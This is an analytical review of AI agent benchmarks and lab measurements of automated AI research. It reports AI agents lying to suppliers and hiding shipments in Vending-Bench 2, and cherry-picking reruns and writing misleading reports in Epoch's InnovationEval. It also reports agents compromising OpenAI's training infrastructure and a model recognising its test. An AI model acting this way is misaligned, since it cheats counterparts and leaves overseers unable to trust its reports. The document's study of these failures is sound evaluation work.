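These are the best settings for each model. On the usual Elo scale, Sonnet's 30-point lead means it would win about 54% of comparisons with Fable.

The benchmark has no human baseline. Its leaderboard ranks models only against each other, so an agent rated 1811 could be better than a good consultant or much worse. On launch day, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, asked for the human scores, according to Blockchain.News' *AA Briefcase Benchmark Reveals Claude Leads, Costs* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies one run per task, so the benchmark also doesn't measure how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task.

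The rubric results are easier to interpret than the ratings, and they were low at launch. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. The compounding formula fits fairly well only for all-pass scoring, since nobody returns the work for correction. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all of them 36% of the time.

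Costs in June ranged from about $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Fable 5. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) gives $26.54 and 45 minutes per task for the newer Fable 5.2. Both figures are averages over the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's general index, including AA-Briefcase, so they don't show that Briefcase tasks have become cheaper.

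The tasks in a project share files and background, but the agent does each one in a separate run and does not get its own earlier work back. This is the most important detail of the method for planning, because the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices. In June, the strongest models took roughly 20 minutes per task, so a "multi-week project" is a series of short jobs set in the same company. Each job still takes some planning, because the agent must work out what the client needs, decide which files to open and stop when the work is done. Artificial Analysis allows it up to 500 turns per task.

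Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced nothing usable, while stronger models more often overlooked some of the requirements. Stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. These results suggest that finding and combining information was at least as much of a problem as planning.

Models that looked more often at images of their own finished pages tended to score higher on presentation. Fable 5 did so 21 times per task on average, compared with about 0.1 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Stronger models may simply do both, but checking finished work is the sort of habit that would raise *r*.

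### Vending-Bench 2: a business that runs for a year

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices. The benchmark comes from Andon Labs, which also lets AI agents run real vending machines. The agent gets $500 and one machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, emails them, orders stock, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

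The current version is harsher than the original. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms of a deal after agreeing to it, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each turn right, its chance of completing 2,000 turns without a mistake would be about two in a billion. Yet the leading agents finish the year with many times their starting money, because a bad order costs some profit but the business continues.

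Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has results from late September:

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |

A simulated year cost $810 in model fees with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. The only comparison with people is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's figure of roughly $63,000 for a strong human strategy, about four times Astra's balance. Andon calculated this from what a good strategy should earn per day rather than measuring people's results, and someone who had to answer thousands of supplier emails might earn a good deal less.

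Most of the failures that Andon describes are failures of honesty. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Grok's policy makes it harder to treat consistency as a virtue, because planning tests are meant to detect written rules that guide later decisions.

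Andon separates lying from forgetting. Models constantly misremember prices, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. A false statement that works as a bluff raises the model's bank balance whether it was a lie or a mistake. Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, though, since Andon reports that Astra, the leader, never lied.

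Results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon's account of Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled from its paper that every product had a set price sensitivity and a base level of sales. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a set-up. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it bargained weakly. Its knowledge of the benchmark is contamination, but it doesn't seem to have helped. Perhaps suspicion made the model too cautious, or perhaps it was a poor negotiator anyway.

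AA-Briefcase and Vending-Bench 2 rank models differently, which suggests that they don't both mainly measure planning. Opus 5.5 is well ahead of Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase but behind it on Vending-Bench. OpenAI's models lead Vending-Bench, but none is in the top 15 on AA-Briefcase. In June, when Fable 5 led AA-Briefcase, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* ranked the model well below Opus 4.7, however much reasoning it was allowed.

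Andon Labs has since moved the exercise into the real world with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. By December 5, 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales between them, and every one was losing money. Most new businesses lose money at first, so it is too early to conclude much from these results. But the models can't recall real customers' responses from a paper, as they might with a simulation.

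### Separating planning from knowledge, memory and tool skill

None of the three tests isolates planning.

| Test | What the agent carries forward | Who notices a failure | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | Its work from earlier tasks in the scenario | A simulated user with the rubric | Programming skill, choice of scaffold |
| AA-Briefcase | Nothing of its own between tasks | The agent, before it hands the work in | Professional knowledge, searching files, presentation |
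| Vending-Bench 2 | Money, stock, notes and dealings with suppliers | The agent, from deliveries and sales | Negotiation, honesty, knowledge of the benchmark |

Vending-Bench 2 comes closest to testing whether agents keep to a plan, because it is the only one of these benchmarks in which an agent must keep commitments for a long time and discover for itself that a plan has failed. However, Andon attributes the best scores to both steady work throughout the year and good purchase prices, which depend largely on bargaining. The scaffold can affect scores just as much. On ten AgencyBench scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the researchers' scaffold and 71.3% in Anthropic's.

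A controlled comparison would hold the model and scaffold fixed and change one thing at a time. *LOCA-bench* (2026) does this by generating the same kind of task in a bare setting or in one full of irrelevant messages, so researchers can attribute a drop in the score to the clutter. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that agents in long episodes had particular trouble tracking facts that changed over many steps, and that the amount of text alone did not explain their failures. The agents also fell back on what they knew from training when the wording offered hints.

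The same approach would work for the vending machine. The designers could fix the wholesale prices, so that bargaining no longer counted, and invent new products and demand patterns, so that remembering the paper was no help. They could then vary three things:

- whether the agent writes its own plan or gets a good one from an expert
- whether it sees a list of its open commitments every morning
- whether a failing supplier announces its closure or just stops delivering

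If the expert's plan raised profits a lot, the agent was bad at choosing subgoals. A large gain from the list would suggest that it had poor memory, and a large gain from the announcement would suggest that it failed to notice trouble. If the agent did badly even with all three kinds of help, it was probably weak at revising its plans or using its tools.

Five or six runs per condition would be too few, since the average for Opus 5 is uncertain by about $2,100 either way. But 30 runs of each of the eight combinations would cost about $25,000 at GPT-6 Sol's price of $104 a run.

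## Research tasks delegated to agents inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Benchmark designers write their tasks in advance and give every agent the same ones. AI companies can also look at how agents handle everyday requests from the companies' own staff. Records of these requests are much closer to real work, but they are harder to compare over time because researchers ask for different things as the models improve.

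### How OpenAI scored its agents

OpenAI published its first results of this kind in September 2026, covering January to July. The tasks were requests that people in its research organization had made to coding agents. OpenAI calls them all researchers, although some build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken.

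OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This makes the classifier's labels better supported than a model's opinion alone, but it leaves some tasks out of the success rate. If an agent succeeded on 40 of 100 requests, failed on 40, and the outcome of the other 20 was unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Successes in the September data could include tasks where a person helped, whereas the figures OpenAI reported in November count only tasks that agents finished without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

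Success rates differed widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but failed on 75% of requests for complex inference code, which serves finished models to users. Monitoring a training run mostly requires noticing when something goes wrong, while inference code has to work with the systems around it and can break because of a small mistake.

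OpenAI's staff use the agents heavily. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October the figure was $2,400. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. These figures measure activity, so an agent that runs all day without making progress also adds to them.

Changes in people's behavior are more persuasive. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. People don't usually stop asking for help unless they are getting it elsewhere. This evidence does not depend on the classifier, but it concerns troubleshooting rather than research as a whole.

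### Why the success rate can change when the agents don't

A researcher who learns which tasks agents do well will give them more of those tasks, so the success rate rises even if the model stays the same. The success rate can also fall, because a researcher who comes to trust the agents may give them harder work.

Suppose researchers make 100 requests per season, and each would take a person about three hours. Some are for monitoring and the rest are for inference code. The success rates for spring and summer are the two that OpenAI reported for October, and the other numbers are invented.

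| Season | Monitoring requests | Code requests | Success at monitoring | Success at code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 10 | 90 | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Summer | 40 | 60 | 79% | 25% | 47% |
| Autumn | 10 | 90 | 85% | 35% | 40% |

Between spring and summer the overall rate rises by 17 points, although the agent is no better at either job. In autumn a new model does both jobs more reliably, but the overall rate falls because researchers are again asking mostly for code. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person does not solve the problem, since every request in the table would take three hours.

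The mix of work that OpenAI gave its agents may have changed between spring and summer. The company sorted this work using a classification of AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, work at which agents later did well. In July, OpenAI also shut down and then restricted part of its training infrastructure after agents had compromised it. Teams had to reorganize their work, which could have changed what they asked agents to do for reasons unrelated to the agents' abilities.

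Selection probably does not explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, because agents also improved on fixed tests during these months. But the published averages are not enough to determine how much of the rise it explains. The Rundown AI also warns that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed.

OpenAI could remove part of the problem by calculating October's success rate with March's mix of tasks. It would be better to save a sample of old requests, with the files as they were then, and run each new model on them. That would also show whether the requests within a category had become easier.

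Random assignment is another way to avoid the problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could improve the result by picking an easier one. However, this was a pilot with a single, clearly scored task, and it compared people using the two models, with no group working without AI.

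### What the evidence shows about the "research intern"

OpenAI's definition of its research intern covers tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but leaves out how often the system must succeed. An agent that completed only one in ten of these tasks could arguably meet the definition, though that success rate would be unacceptable in a human intern.

The longest tasks discussed in the text of OpenAI's September report take four to eight hours. The November figures allow a rough guess about longer tasks. The table applies METR's S-shaped curve to the two success rates for each month, treating "two to four hours" as 2.8 hours and "four to eight" as 5.7, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

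| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, two to four hours (OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, four to eight hours (OpenAI) | 13% | 35% |
| Implied success on a task of three eight-hour days | 3% | 17% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curve is drawn through only two points, too few to test it, and the last three rows extrapolate beyond OpenAI's figures. Still, an agent that finishes 35% of day-long tasks on its own is unlikely to finish most three-day tasks. If OpenAI's intern does three-day tasks dependably, it is probably because people keep correcting it, as they did in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data.

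The evidence is thinner for the "research" part of the name. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output in the September data. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If the account of GPT-6.2 Astra is right, agents had begun to contribute more than labor. A record of where those insights came from would show whether Codex proposed them or helped people work them out.

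The same report includes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that people who know the agents well value them highly, although the trade was hypothetical.

### Naam's comparison with the METR chart

OpenAI's success rates look low compared with METR's 27-hour horizon. Ramez Naam, a commentator and investor, focused on this contrast in his November article. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict both METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress soon becomes explosive. He attributes part of the gap to benchmark tasks being tidy.

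Naam compares horizons at 80% success. He puts the horizon of the best models available on September 1 at 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his figure for Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The OpenAI figure is fairly well supported, since the curve in the table gives 16 minutes from only two data points. Naam's Google figure depends on his reading of the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. It deserves less weight here than the OpenAI figure, which OpenAI's own percentages roughly reproduce.

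The 26.7-hour figure is more doubtful. Naam reconstructed it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than from METR measurements. METR's best public result in November was 27 hours, but at 50% success. With the slope METR found for GPT-5, a model with that result would have an 80% horizon of only about five hours, which is roughly 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times.

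Naam also gives a fairer comparison, matching each company's data with the estimate for the same model instead of the best model of the day. This gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. At 50% success the ratio is smaller still, at about 12 (27 hours against the 2.2 hours in the table).

The gap is still large, and some of it may come from different ways of counting human time. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code, then a job OpenAI counts as two hours might take one of METR's contractors most of a day. Equally capable agents could therefore have a much shorter measured horizon at OpenAI.

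Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The table shows a similar pattern from March to October, when the 80% horizon barely moved. But the 50% horizon more than doubled over that period, doubling about every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve and limited the rise in the 80% horizon. Kwa had warned about this effect. Progress at OpenAI therefore looks much slower at 80% than at 50%, and changes in what researchers delegate affect both figures.

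Naam records three objections to his argument:

- ECI may not be the ideal measure.
- Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.
- Some of the tasks may be impossible.

The comparison with METR's own result shows that the objection about ECI casts some doubt on the ratio of 133. The objection matters less for the smaller ratios, because a wide gap remains when METR's measured horizon replaces the reconstructed one.

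METR's designers check that their benchmark tasks can be done, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when nobody could. Suppose a fifth of OpenAI's requests of every length were impossible. Leaving them out would raise October's success rates from 46% and 35% to about 58% and 44%. The same curve would then give horizons of about 4.1 hours at 50% and 44 minutes at 80%. That would close a good part of the gap, but METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours would still be more than six times as long as OpenAI's.

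Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of what agents will do in a company, but it is much weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The objection about Anthropic is the hardest to settle because Anthropic has not released success rates in as much detail as OpenAI has, which Naam sharply criticizes.

### Anthropic's own index

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where its computing power goes. To measure the first, it grades tasks on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely alone.

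In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

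This design avoids part of OpenAI's selection problem. The index covers the work people keep for themselves as well as the requests they send to agents, so researchers cannot raise it just by sending agents only the easy jobs. The design's main weakness is that one Claude model collects the evidence about Claude and another judges it, and the two may well make the same mistakes. Levels of autonomy are also hard to grade consistently, even for the human raters in Ding and colleagues' audit. The 26% measures how much work Claude leads, not how often it succeeds, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

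### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for the effect on Anthropic's models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

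METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

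The estimate depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Reasonable alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The conclusion also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the results for unreleased models rule out that explanation, but outsiders can't test those models.

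METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously. AI could still speed up research a lot, because agents that handle debugging and monitoring leave people more time for other work.

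Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It had to leave out material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

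Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since an account of which training methods work best would help its competitors. But readers can see only the weaker part of the case and have to trust METR about the rest. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so independent experts might have read it differently. METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped, midway through the work, a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

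METR (2026) was more cautious about a single model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in observations it recorded on September 23, before it had finished the larger assessment. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In June, METR had thought the earlier Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

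The judgment about Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one test, a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun with a limited budget. In the Speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. This is real AI research, and agents do best at this kind of work because it has a very clear score.

Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research, so its wording of such findings matters. In August it publicly reported that AI had significantly increased its pace, but by less than a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Markus Brinsa compares this with the report's private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated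 a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

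## Tests of AI research agents against results they had not seen

Outsiders can check very little of what AI companies report about their own agents, but they can run tests themselves. They take a research question that people have recently answered well, give it to an agent that does not know the answer, and compare the two results. Using an answer the agent has not seen guards against contamination, and the test covers parts of research that most coding benchmarks leave out, such as thinking of a method and deciding when to give up on it.

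To test an agent on a result it hasn't seen, a tester can use a published paper that is newer than the model's training data and block the agent's internet access. If researchers share a paper that isn't public yet, the agent can use the whole web. Published papers are plentiful, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has seen one, a risk that is lower with unpublished papers, which are much harder to get.

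An agent might also find a good answer that nobody else thought of, so the tests below compare how good the results are and don't require the agent to arrive at the same idea.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a better way to train language models after their initial training (David Owen and Lynette Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The answer to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from the paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published in January 2026.

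In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, a model writes a program and gets a single number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The number doesn't show which part of a long program was wrong, but a failed program often produces an error message that does. SDPO turns these messages into a much more detailed training signal, using the model as its own teacher.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The agents had to think of a method, program it, run the experiments and analyze them. Epoch AI measured their results against a strong existing method, the baseline:

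$$\text{share of the human gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent with 15% of the gain would have scored 51.5.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods in Sol's prior knowledge, so the result was slightly useful but probably not original. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

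Anthropic's safeguards may have contributed to Fable 5's failure on Epoch AI's test, so the result may understate what the underlying model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

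Both agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was, and a person who relied on them would have concluded that the agents had succeeded. When the agents got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training results vary by chance, so keeping the best scores makes a useless method look good. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of its measurements. Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

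While Epoch AI was finishing the study, Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI could not use these models to test whether they would have invented the method, but it could test whether knowing the method was enough. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
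| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement on the baseline |
| Claude Fable 5 | Epoch AI supplied the paper | Fell short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, gave up after several bad experiments and fell short |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Rebuilt part of SDPO and got the highest score, but still fell short |

Astra's account of the work did not mention SDPO, although Astra had searched the starting code for that name. A reader without the transcript might have credited Astra with an invention.

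In the last three rows, agents that had the idea still couldn't match the paper. A lack of ideas alone therefore can't explain the low scores of Sol and Fable 5 in the first two rows, because carrying out the idea was also hard.

The test was also hard. Epoch AI chose SDPO after its inventors had shown that it worked, and researchers try many training methods that never lead to a paper like theirs. A capable human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing comparable. Although the result rests on a single method, it is good evidence that these agents couldn't reliably produce a strong new method on demand. It is weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher.

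### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents using two papers that were not yet public and had the papers' authors grade the agents. They call this a shadow evaluation. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other is about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character, which can make the model's predictions unreliable.

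The questions contained no hints about promising approaches. For each one, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for GPUs and full web access. The people running the test stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable paper. The agents did the rest of the engineering themselves, including repairing rented GPU machines that kept crashing. They also reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

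The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre" and said the writing was so heavily hedged that it often hid what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected to its central argument, that no signal inside the model would work because the few the agent had tried did not.

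The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, and both authors found them reasonable. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, got weak results and dropped them. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done. Kirgis and colleagues admit that their design may have encouraged this, since the agent had to hand in a paper of some kind.

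Criticism didn't help the agents much. A second copy of the model reviewed their drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it mixed serious ones with minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

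A different model and scaffold didn't solve the problem. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent found real data, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

### Were the graders blind?

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on a different answer to the same question. Their own work may have biased their grades. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own preprints and preferred those that resembled their own ideas.

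The graders also weren't independent of the study. Africa and Nguyen co-wrote it, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the tests, co-wrote the original paper on tables. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

Blind reviewers would probably have rejected both papers too. The agents' starting ideas were close to the authors', so a preference for familiar ideas should have helped the agents at first. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. The AI reviewer, which had no competing answer of its own, didn't accept them either. The exact scores are less trustworthy, and two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Blind review by outside experts would remove the conflict of interest, but those experts would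 know the questions less well. Conference review also has other problems as a test of AI research.

### When every attempt gets a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on research with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and got a score. It then repeated the process with access to notes on its earlier attempts and the other agents' results.

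Chen and colleagues measured each behavior with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

This looks like Epoch AI's formula, but the target is a perfect score instead of a human result, so the percentages can't be compared.

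The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, while a method that closes half the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

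For each of the ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Because the testers hid part of the evaluation rather than a known answer, the test shows that a method works beyond the benchmarks the agents practiced on, but not that it is new.

The human comparison covers seven of the ten problems. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

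The comparison heavily favored the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without ever seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. There were only thirty human ideas across seven problems, or about four per problem. On three of the problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had no qualifying human result to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They acknowledge that the researchers couldn't improve their ideas and that picking the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result.

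The score contributed a great deal to this success. Suppose only 2% of an agent's ideas work. A single idea will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 150 works is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$$

The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but the agents built on one another's work. It still shows why mediocre judgment can be enough when ideas are easy to test. The agents don't have to pick the good ideas in advance, because they can test each one and compare the scores. Without scores, somebody would have to read 150 proposals and choose among them.

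This may also be why human guidance didn't improve performance. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. They suggest that current agents may not need such guidance, but this holds only for problems where a bad start wastes only half an hour of training. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had no measure that would have shown they had dropped a good idea too soon.

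People had already done much of the difficult work by choosing what to measure. When agents optimized for one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Somebody had to know that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) needs testing with several kinds of attack.

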